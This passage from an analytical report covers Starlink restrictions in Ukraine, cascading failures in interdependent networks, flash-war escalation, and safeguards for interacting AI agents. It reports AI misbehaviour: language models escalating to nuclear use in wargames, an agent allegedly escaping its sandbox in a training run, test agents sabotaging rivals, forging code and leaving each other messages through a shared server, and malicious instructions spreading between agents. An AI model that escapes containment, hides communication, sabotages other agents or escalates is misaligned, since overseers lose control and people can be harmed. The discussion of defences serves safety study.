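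By 31 January, Starlink terminals had a speed limit. The Insider puts it at 90 km/h, while The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports a preliminary figure of about 75. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) adds that a terminal rebooted if it exceeded 90 km/h for two minutes. A drone flying at a Shahed's usual 185 km/h would cover about 6 km before its pilot lost contact. The limit was quick to introduce because it didn't depend on knowing who owned a terminal, but this meant it also stopped Ukrainians from using ordinary Starlink on fast drones.

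Under the whitelist, a terminal could work in Ukraine from 2 February only if its owner had registered it. Ukraine compiles the list, and SpaceX blocks all other terminals. Civilians register at post offices and government service centres, companies online, and soldiers through the army's DELTA system, according to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*. A cabinet resolution thus changed which devices a private American network would serve.

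Russian terminals stopped working along the front on 5 February. Some Ukrainian soldiers also lost their connections because they had not registered terminals they had bought themselves. The Insider reports that Russian troops went back to radios and field telephones, and that Russian reconnaissance flights fell sharply in the area where one of its Ukrainian sources was fighting.

### What the cut-off did on the battlefield

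The cut-off seems to have had a large effect. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February but no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. Between 11 and 15 February, Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres, its fastest gain since June 2023, according to an analysis of Institute for the Study of War data in blue News' *Ukraine recaptures more territory in just a few days*. The institute thought the counterattacks were "likely" taking advantage of the cut-off.

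The count of clashes is the weaker evidence. Clashes averaged about 180 a day in January and February, so 1 February was unusually violent, and the number fell three days before the terminals failed in large numbers. Ukrainian commanders also disagreed in The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*. One reported that assaults had slowed, and another that nothing had changed noticeably. One drone operator expected the measure to gain only a few weeks.

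The territorial gain is better evidence, though a more cautious estimate for the sectors south of Zaporizhzhia and north of Huliaipole was only 49 square kilometres. The cut-off affected the whole front, but the gains were concentrated about 80 km east of the city of Zaporizhzhia, where Ukraine had moved large forces. Most plausibly, the cut-off made it easier for Ukraine to attack where it already had enough troops. Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, denied that the cut-off had made Russian drone forces less effective, and pro-war Russian bloggers dismissed the denial.

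Russia then attacked the registration process. Censor.NET's *Russian agent detained who verified over 1,000 Starlink terminals for Russia* reports that in July Ukraine's security service detained a man in Dnipro who had allegedly registered more than 1,000 terminals for Russian forces. Russian intelligence officers had noticed him through Telegram channels that advertised easy money, and he used other people's names at post offices. The Kyiv Independent's *SBU detains alleged Russian agent accused of registering 27 Starlink terminals* (2026) describes a smaller scheme in August. An influence operator who hijacks a social media account uses the same trick of hiding behind a real person's name.

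Khimich concludes that a network open to civilians cannot reliably keep out military users, so a government must either restrict civilian use or accept abuse. That is true if "reliably" means completely. But 1,000 terminals are only about 0.5% of the roughly 200,000 in Ukraine, and the security service blocked them once it found them. The speed limit still applied to ordinary Starlink, so a fraudulently registered terminal could connect a Russian command post but could not steer a fast drone for long. The whitelist and the speed limit together protect Ukraine better than the whitelist alone.

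### The same limit in reverse

Ukraine's own fast drones used Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, which the February speed limit did not cover. Overnight on 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing connection above about 160 km/h. Meduza reports that the threshold dropped to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later. Full speed returned on 24 October, the day Ravid (2026) reported it in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*. The limit came back on 10 November, and by the end of the month it reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory.

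Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limit. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two US officials and a Western official for the claim in its title. A senior US official denied that the president had made such a request. *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, attributes the order to Musk himself. President Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." Musk says that the US government controls Starshield, but the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, says that the decision is Musk's. SpaceX told Ukraine that it had imposed no restrictions and blamed a technical problem.

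If the Reuters account is right, harm spread from the physical domain to the political, then to the digital, and back to the physical. Ukrainian drones hit Russian refineries, and Trump blamed the strikes for high energy prices before the midterm elections. American officials complained about the strikes at a meeting in Miami on 9 October. Days later the satellite link slowed down, which also slowed Ukraine's interceptors. The timing is consistent with a link between the complaints and the slowdown, but it does not prove a motive, and neither the order nor the name of whoever gave it is public.

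The limit made satellite-guided interceptors nearly useless against jet-powered drones, because at 160 km/h they could not catch even an ordinary Shahed from behind. In The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says*, the president says that some Russian strikes succeeded for this reason. It is unclear how much the limit weakened air defence as a whole. TechRadar reports that in September, before the limit, the air force's spokesman put the success rate against jet-powered drones at only about 60%, so many were already getting through. If Russia launched 100 jet-powered drones a day, each percentage point drop in that rate would let about one more through per day. Ukraine had other weapons, and its ground-launched Sting interceptors were unaffected because their terminals stay still.

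The effect on Ukraine's attacks behind Russian lines is harder to judge. Stefan Korshak of the Kyiv Post, cited by TechRadar, wrote that the drones used in these attacks had cut Russian fuel deliveries by road by 60%, but that they flew at about twice the permitted speed and the limit effectively shut the campaign down. Pilots interviewed in Mint's report describe a gradual loss of efficiency instead. They still hit vehicles but lose more drones on the way, and the speed at which the connection fails seems to vary. The pilots' account is more convincing for November, because they were still flying then.

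Replacing the link is slow. Some units use HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, but it needs specialists on hand. Mobile networks cover only some areas, and chains of relay drones delay the video. Many drones would have to go back to the manufacturer before they could use another system. In February, Russian units had faced much the same problem. In both cases, many units had come to rely on one supplier because its service worked better than the alternatives, which gave great power to whoever could change the settings.

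### Interdependent networks

The power grid and the communication network depend on each other. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models, in an idealised case, how failures can spread between two such networks. It starts from the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003, when the shutdown of power stations disabled parts of the communication network, which caused more power stations to fail.

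In a simple model, one network consists of power stations and another of the computers that control them. Each network has many nodes (stations or computers) joined by random links, with an average of *k* links per node. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. A node must also be connected to the main body of its own network to work. If a storm destroys some stations, their computers stop, which cuts other computers off from the main body. The stations paired with those computers then stop, which isolates further stations, and so on until no more nodes fail or none are left working.

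Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the storm and *S* the share still working at the end. In a single network, a surviving node works if at least one of its links leads to the main body. It has *kS* such links on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−*kS*). Therefore

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*)).

With two interdependent networks, a pair of partners must be connected in both, so the bracket appears twice:

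*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))².

The first equation has a solution above zero whenever *p* is greater than 1/*k*, but the second has one only if *p* is at least about 2.455/*k*. With an average of four links per node, a single network can therefore lose up to 75% of its nodes before it falls apart, while the interdependent pair can lose only about 39%. The table gives solutions of the two equations for *k* = 4.

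| Nodes destroyed at random | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The pair also fails without much warning. A single network shrinks gradually as the damage approaches 75%. The interdependent pair still has more than a third of its nodes working after an initial loss of 38%, but none after an initial loss of 40%. An operator who judged the danger by how much still worked would see a damaged but usable system just before it collapsed.

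Real systems are usually less fragile than this, because the model leaves out repairs, batteries and substitutes, and makes every node depend completely on its partner. In 2015 Ukraine's substations didn't depend completely on their computers, since engineers could close the breakers by hand. Some of the same researchers later found that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work without the other network. Batteries at phone masts and fibre-optic cables on interceptors also reduce the dependence.

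The model fits the Starlink case even less well. The October limit hit every fast terminal at once and spared the stationary ones, so the damage was not random. The dependence also ran mostly one way, since Starlink doesn't need Ukrainian drones to work. The political domain isn't a network of this kind, because a parliament or an alliance has no fixed number of links whose loss would predict when it stops working. The model supports the limited conclusion that engineers who test the grid and the communication network separately can badly overestimate how much damage the two will survive together, but it cannot give a threshold for the three domains.

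### Did machines carry the harm, or people?

In most of these cases, people carried the harm from one domain to the next. Airport managers closed the runways, and politicians decided whom to suspect. Members of a parliament took up the Medicare case, and rioters chose to attack hotels. In the 2015 grid attack, people operated the hijacked computers. By contrast, Russian strikes on the grid put phone masts out of service without any reaction from people or software, because the masts ran out of power.

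Industroyer is the only case in the table in which one machine did physical harm by sending commands to another without a person at the controls. It was automated only in the narrow sense that its makers had decided in advance what it would do. The Starlink case is mixed because people agreed on the rule and software then applied it to thousands of terminals. When a drone's terminal rebooted in flight, the response was automatic, and nobody had approved it for that particular drone.

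Harm spreads much faster when machines pass it directly to each other than when people have to act in between. The booksellers' loop and the Flash Crash grew because each machine's output went straight into another machine. When a loop has to pass through a cabinet meeting or a phone call to SpaceX, somebody can refuse at each step. Nine days passed between the train strike and the mass disconnection on 5 February, which left time to warn Ukrainian units, though not enough for all of them to register. But people also act on anger and false beliefs. At Copenhagen airport, the drones, if there were any, may have had nothing to do with the accusation that followed.

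### Would three separate fields be enough?

One could reasonably conclude from this that the three domains don't belong in one subject. Power engineers and computer security specialists already study attacks on the grid together, air-defence specialists know how to stop drones, and political scientists know how rumours and accusations spread. Each group has its own evidence and can test its claims. On this view, saying that a drone sighting had political effects only means that events have consequences, and a theory broad enough to cover both Industroyer and the Southport riots would be too vague to predict either. The table partly supports this view, because people rather than machines carried most of the effects from one domain to another.

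In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) survey threats to AI agents that control equipment, and argue that these go beyond the traditional models of either the digital or the physical domain. One example is a check used to detect fake recordings. The frequency of mains electricity fluctuates slightly and leaves a trace in audio and video, which an investigator can use to check when somebody made a recording. The check needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, but a protective relay on a power grid works in cycles of 4 milliseconds, so it would go through at least 3,750 cycles before the check finished. A specialist who knew only about fake recordings might recommend the check for the relay, where it is useless. Hatami and colleagues suggest using it to authenticate operators' commands instead.

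The survey also warns that a convincing fake voice or video could persuade a human supervisor to approve a dangerous action. The supervisor, meant as a safeguard, can therefore also be the weak point through which harm spreads. The survey covers only computers and the equipment they control, so it doesn't support extending this argument to elections or diplomacy.

Starshield is the main reason to include politics. An engineer could have tested the new interceptors' motors, cameras and software in September and correctly found that they worked. The forecast would still have been wrong in October, because the satellite link depended on a relationship between two governments and a company. Understanding the dispute over the refineries would have improved the forecast more than another test flight. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting, seems to have learned this, since it is reconsidering an air-launched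 interceptor that would need a fast-moving satellite terminal.

Those who favor keeping the fields separate can answer that this is ordinary supply risk, which any competent buyer considers, and that nobody needs a general theory to ask who can switch something off. That is a fair answer, but Ukrainian forces, among the most experienced drone users in the world, still made Starlink the default link for their newest interceptors. They probably understood the risk and accepted it because nothing else was as good, and no theory would have changed that.

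The dispute is partly about what researchers want from the categories. Separate fields are better at explaining why a breaker opened or why a rumour spread. Studying the domains together helps with the narrower task of listing what each system depends on and who controls it. Researchers could test whether it helps by giving past cases to single-field teams and mixed teams, and asking them what happened next. If the mixed teams did no better on the October restrictions or the airport closures, there would be little reason to keep the three domains in one subject.

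## Could a clash between machines start or widen a war?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries about a "flash war", a term modelled on the Flash Crash. Opposing machines would react to each other so quickly that the fighting grew beyond what either government wanted before people could stop it. Nobody would have the chance to decide not to pass the harm on, as an airport manager or a minister can. A flash war might start a war between countries at peace or widen a limited one.

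A flash war could start without a malfunction, as the Flash Crash did. Escalation is accidental if nobody intended the act, as when faulty software launches a missile. It is inadvertent if a commander intended the act but didn't expect the other side to see it as a serious provocation.

### The flash-war argument

The argument assumes that both sides have forces that choose and attack targets by themselves. So far this is true only in limited cases. Since the 1980s, some warships have had air-defence systems with an automatic mode that the crew switches on when missiles may arrive too fast for people to handle, but navies have seldom used it in combat. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that the drones in Ukraine were mostly remote-controlled and did not work together. He thought warfare between large autonomous forces might be several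 decades away. The interceptor that flew itself into a Shahed in June 2026 suggests that parts of such warfare may arrive sooner, but a person had picked the target. Russia and Ukraine were also already at war, so their machines could widen that war but not start it.

For the most part, neither side knows how the other's machines will react, because armed forces keep their software secret. Scharre points out that good test results don't show how a system will behave against an enemy system its makers have never seen. The booksellers had the same problem with each other's pricing rules.

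Whether machines react faster than commanders depends on the weapon. Missile defences have only seconds to respond and software can respond in less, but drones have to fly to their targets. Suppose a clash starts with 10 drones and each response is 30% larger than the last, so the 18th response involves more than 1,000 drones. If drones take ten minutes to launch and arrive, the clash takes three hours to reach that size. A commander who needs half an hour to find out and intervene can stop it when responses have grown to about 22 drones. If each response takes ten seconds, the clash reaches 1,000 drones in three minutes, long before the commander can act. A flash war is therefore more plausible between computer networks or missile batteries than between today's drones.

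Fighting may speed up even if nobody wants it to. Scharre cites Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the US should respond if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions. Commanders who would rather keep control may have to give up some of it to avoid losing.

Finally, nobody can stop both sides at once. Scharre noted in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have. Either government could halt its own machines, which would end the loop if the enemy's machines only react. But a commander can't be sure of that, and switching off a defence during an attack could be disastrous. The governments could also call each other, but a missile exchange might be over before anyone answered.

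Even if all this held, the comparison with markets leaves out a step. A fall in price directly prompts other programs to sell, but the loss of a drone doesn't directly start a war. For the fighting to spread to new kinds of target, such as bases or cities, either machines must have permission to attack them or people must decide to do so. A warship's automatic mode only shoots down incoming weapons. Russia's Perimeter, a Soviet-built system for ordering a nuclear counterattack if the leadership has been killed, comes closest to automatic retaliation, but it reportedly still depends on officers on duty.

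Governments have also said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some such commitment. These commitments cover only nuclear weapons, and a war could start and spread a long way without their use.

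### People playing with imaginary machines

RAND, an American research institute, tested the idea in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. A real government that did this by giving its machines more freedom would hand them decisions at the most dangerous point in a crisis.

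RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially attempts to reduce tension. A captain might turn a ship away to show that he doesn't want a fight, but a tracking program might record only a change of course. Crewed forces may also deter better than uncrewed ones, although players in RAND's wargame did not necessarily see replacing crews with machines as a weaker commitment to an ally.

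RAND called the study exploratory and recommended further wargames. The organisers of any wargame decide how the imaginary machines behave, so the result shows that fast machines can cause escalation under plausible rules, but it does not show how often real ones would.

### Language models playing leaders

More recent studies let AI models make the decisions, acting as national leaders rather than as weapons. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), one model at a time controlled all eight invented countries in a simulated crisis. Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

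In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the US and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met in six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

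Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones are aimed at an enemy's homeland. At least one side used tactical weapons in 95% of the games. In the table, a model's game against itself counts twice because the model played both sides, so each model has 14 performances.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or beyond | Reached all-out nuclear war |
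|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war either time. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of nuclear strikes on the battlefield in the other. Payne had programmed the game so that each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced, by accident, with one up to three steps more forceful. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 86% of games, as one would expect when small risks recur. If each action has a 10% chance of an accident, 20 actions produce at least one accident 88% of the time.

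Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The game's rules may explain the models' escalation more simply. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. The models saw descriptions of the actions rather than their scores, but they could see the territory change. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded more. In its four games without a deadline against other models, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint, and it lost all four. Because the game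 rewarded escalation, the results are weaker evidence of how the models would behave if restraint could also succeed.

A small experiment points the same way. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame between two AI-run nuclear powers with a border dispute. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The two countries avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson instructed one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The game also differed from Payne's in that the players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate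 the effects of goals and menus.

Jensen and colleagues ran a test that had no winner. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the countries and the wording, and repeated every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

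This is far from 95%, but Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's average game involved about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear use. Counting games rather than choices therefore explains some of the difference, and Payne's rules may explain much of the rest.

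The models in these studies played presidents, and no weapon in use works like that. An interceptor's software recognises a shape and steers towards it. It can't threaten an enemy, offer a concession or switch targets from drones to cities. The simulations are more relevant to governments that take advice from AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists unreliable recommendations to defence planners as a danger distinct from that of fast weapons. In another study, language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame about a US-China conflict, according to Jensen and colleagues. A person would still have to accept a model's advice, but aggressive advice could make war more likely even if no machine fired a weapon.

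### Losing a machine instead of a crew

If wars start because leaders retaliate, it matters how they react to losing a machine. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave 28 people with military experience a crisis in which an invented country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an allied country. He randomly divided them into seven teams, each with 30 minutes to plan a response. The scenario was identical for every team, except that four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

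None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, but all three teams whose crew was killed did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. The teams' discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". They still feared that ignoring the attack would encourage more, so they suggested measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force.

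Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. But all the officers were American, the players were not the politicians who usually decide whether to go to war, and no opposing team responded to their moves. Players also considered only one loss. Lin-Greenberg thinks repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country that has few of them.

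Losing a crew makes a forceful response more likely than losing a drone does, but it doesn't make war inevitable. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents weren't identical, but they involved the same countries and the same border. Russia still did not go to war with Turkey. Nor did the US attack North Korea in 1969 after North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane and killed 31 Americans.

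Relations between the US and Iran were already very poor when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone on 20 June 2019, as The World's *Ladder Theory Part I* (2022) recounts. The drone cost about $130 million. President Trump said he called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him about 150 people would die. He considered that out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The US carried out a cyberattack instead.

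The US military said that a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023, and that the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and the US did not retaliate with force.

The 2019 and 2023 incidents are good evidence about how governments react to losing a drone, but weak evidence against a flash war. People fired the Iranian missile, flew the Russian fighter and operated both American drones, and they had hours or days to decide what to do next. Neither case shows what happens when machines on both sides fire back automatically.

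### Do cheap losses make war less likely?

If shooting down a drone draws only a mild response, governments have less reason to hold back from doing it, and their rivals have less reason to keep drones at home. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Lin-Greenberg calls this a "moral hazard" in his 2025 book. NATO countries have tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their airspace, but when three crewed Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, the alliance intercepted them and didn't try to shoot them down.

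More frequent clashes could cancel out the benefit of milder responses to drone incidents. If two countries have two incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war over ten years is about 18%. If drones reduce the risk per incident to 1 in 1,000 but increase the number of incidents to 40 a year, the chance rises to about 33%. With 10 incidents a year, it falls to about 10%. Drones make war less likely only if they reduce the risk per incident by a larger factor than they increase the number of incidents. Nobody has measured either factor well, because such wars are rare. Lin-Greenberg finds that clashes involving drones have become common and have mostly not escalated, which is encouraging but can't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000.

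The risk per incident also depends on who gets hurt. The drone in the wargame was unarmed, and its loss killed nobody. A Shahed that strays across a border into a block of flats is also uncrewed, but the country it hits would have deaths to respond to. An automatic air-defence system might also mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The victims' governments were allies and knew the shootings were mistakes. A rival would have to decide whether to believe that explanation. In Payne's games, an opponent likewise saw the more forceful action but not the accident behind it.

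### Who decides whether to retaliate?

The reassuring cases all involved people who could choose not to retaliate. The flash-war argument concerns what happens if governments give up that choice to save time, so evidence that people show restraint doesn't refute it. Scharre's best example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov distrusted the new system, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and learned that ground radars had detected nothing. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

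Human control is not always a safeguard. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow, which nearly led to American strikes on the island. President Kennedy chose to wait. Scharre argues that people can follow a vague order, such as one to defend themselves, without starting a war because they understand what a war would mean. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that current language models also seem to understand the stakes and that developers could train them to be cautious.

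It is reasonable to object to comparing Petrov with a fixed rule, but a model's understanding of the stakes would not be enough for a government to rely on it. The government would also need to know what the model would recommend. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions. The order of the options varied between attempts, but that should not change a reliable adviser's answer. People can also give inconsistent advice, but there is normally time for someone to question it. If the US had authorised its machines in 2019 to strike any missile battery that fired on an American drone, they could have attacked before Trump heard the estimate of 150 deaths.

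## What limits the damage when machines meet?

Most safeguards for machines that interact with other machines make them slower, less trusting or less free to act, which also prevents some useful work. For example, a government that lets people decide whether to retaliate responds more slowly but gives them time to think. Each safeguard also interrupts only one way of doing harm, so a rate limit doesn't expose a forged message and a signature doesn't stop a price spiral.

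### Slowing and stopping loops

A rate limit caps how often a machine may act, and it can have very little downside. In Anthropic's queue test, agents requested a place 30 times a second. A limit of one request a second would cut the traffic to one-thirtieth without changing any agent's share of the places.

A circuit breaker halts activity when some measurement goes out of bounds, as the five-second pause did in the Flash Crash. An alarm that only alerts people is much slower. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an example alleged in the state's complaint. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers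 intervened. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the July breach, or roughly 150 to 300 an hour, a pace that would allow 300 to 600 actions in two hours.

Automatic stops also interrupt legitimate work. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and the circuit breaker wrongly trips on one in 10,000, it trips 100 times a day. Five-second pauses would add up to about eight minutes, but 15-minute reviews by a person would take 25 hours. An opponent can also trip a breaker on purpose, much as anyone with a drone can close an airport. And a breaker works best when somebody can stop everyone at once, as an exchange can stop its traders, but nobody has that power over two armies in a flash war.

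Rate limits usually apply to each account, so an agent limited to one request a second can make 30 a second by opening 30 accounts.

### Names and permissions

Verifiable identity closes that gap. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against a public key that a registry links to the agent's owner. If an agent misbehaves, the registry can revoke its key, and other agents then ignore it. Lazer and colleagues describe one such system, BlockA2A, which also anchors its logs in a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can easily rewrite. Signatures would have exposed the forgery in Anthropic's backend test, where agents planted malicious code that seemed to come from a rival.

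But a signature proves only which key signed a message, not that the sender is honest or that the key's owner still controls it. The attack on Hugging Face used genuine logins, and a man in Dnipro allegedly registered Russian Starlink terminals in other people's names. Identity therefore helps most after an incident, when investigators want to know who was responsible and whom to shut out. It also creates a political problem if platforms extend it to people, because some users have good reasons to stay anonymous.

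Scoped permissions limit each agent to the access its task requires. Anthropic's three agents could sabotage each other because each could disable the others' accounts and stop their programs. If each had been able to change only its own copy of the code, their instructions would still have conflicted, but the dispute would probably have ended with a blocked installation. But somebody has to work out in advance what access every task needs, and agents get stuck when they are given too little.

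The person may also overlook a route the machines can use to communicate. OpenAI meant its test agents to work alone, but they could all write to the server they installed software from, and they used it to leave each other messages.

### How the shape of a group changes its safety

Dividing up access can even make a group of agents more dangerous. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) took three existing tests in which a user asks an AI system to do something harmful. They kept the tasks the same but organised the agents in 13 different ways. Most of the experiments used the language model GPT-4o.

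In a star, a coordinator divides the task among specialists, which don't exchange messages with each other. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, the agents exchange messages directly, without a coordinator. In the browser test, one specialist could only open pages, another could only fill in forms, a third could only scroll and the fourth could only click. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each group completed.

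| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Writing code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star, two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The lone agent refused 75% of the harmful browser tasks at the planning stage, while the star with two specialists refused 40%. According to Hagag and colleagues, this is because a specialist told to click a button cannot see what the click is for, and the coordinator splits up the work without judging it. A coordinator with a single general-purpose worker completed 5% of the harmful tasks, half as many as the lone agent. In the code test, the chain ran from design to coding to review to testing, as in an ordinary software team, so a harmful request probably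 looked like a normal specification by the time it reached the later agents.

The mesh limited harm well in the browser test, perhaps because every agent could see the whole goal and refuse it. But it completed only 81% of ordinary tasks, compared with 93% for the lone agent. Giving the mesh's agents a shared memory of everything the group had done raised its figure to 98% and barely changed the share of harmful tasks it completed, at 8%. In the desktop test, the same shared memory raised the share of harmful tasks the mesh completed from 13.6% to 18.2%. No arrangement was safest in all three tests.

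Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In the desktop test, 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven, but the gap between 10% and 38% in the browser test is far too large to be chance. The study covers only a malicious user, not agents that attack each other, and Hagag and colleagues did not test groups with a dedicated monitor.

The main remedy is a better model. GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement, and it completed none of the harmful coding tasks. Two weaker models completed many more of the harmful browser tasks when the researchers split the work between two specialists. Qwen3-VL went from 9% to 40%, and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. However, in the desktop test even strong models became more vulnerable when a coordinator simply delegated the work. An organisation whose agents come from several suppliers also can't assume that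 all of them are well trained.

### Different models and suppliers

Organisations have good reason to use several suppliers, because a trick that fools one model may not fool another. Suppose any model has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and a company runs agents in five departments. If every department uses the same model, there is a 5% chance that all five fail. If each uses a different model and the models fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about one in three million, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 23%.

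Variety therefore replaces a rare disaster with more frequent small failures. This is an improvement only if a compromised department can't bring down the others, which depends on limiting what each model is permitted to do. Without those limits, an attacker can pick the weakest model and use it to do what the stronger ones refuse.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Models often share training data and so make the same mistakes, and every extra model needs its own tests and staff. The second supplier may be much worse than the first, as Ukrainian units that relied on Starlink found. For most organisations, a backup and a monitor built on a different model are probably more realistic than five versions of every system.

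### Instructions that spread

Malicious instructions can pass from agent to agent much as a worm passes between computers. *Prompt Infection* (2024) describes simulated groups in which one agent started with such an instruction. In groups of 30, 40 and 50 agents, the instruction reached every member after 21% to 24% of the simulation's turns. The instruction lasted because it also manipulated the score for each memory's importance. Without that manipulation, the number of infected agents quickly fell to zero.

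The condition for an outbreak resembles the one for a runaway loop. The instruction spreads if each infected agent passes it on successfully to more than one other. If each would normally infect three, a defence has to protect more than two-thirds of the agents to stop the spread. Microsoft Research found early signs that protecting fewer may sometimes be enough, since a small fraction of cautious agents limited how far attacks travelled through a network. It also found that when information passes through a chain of unaware agents, no single agent can easily tell where an attack began.

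*Cowpox* proposes distributing "cure samples" that teach agents to recognise and resist an attack. This seems reasonable when one company owns all the agents. But if the agents have different owners, a cure that spreads unasked would raise the same problem as Welchia, a worm that patched computers without permission.

Defences against malicious instructions that spread between agents can also make the agents worse at working together. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of agents with a shared objective, in which an attacker controls one agent and uses it to corrupt the rest. They tried general safety instructions and "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a malicious instruction safely. These defences reduced how far malicious instructions spread and how often agents followed them, but also tended to make the agents worse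 at cooperating, a loss researchers call the multi-agent security tax.

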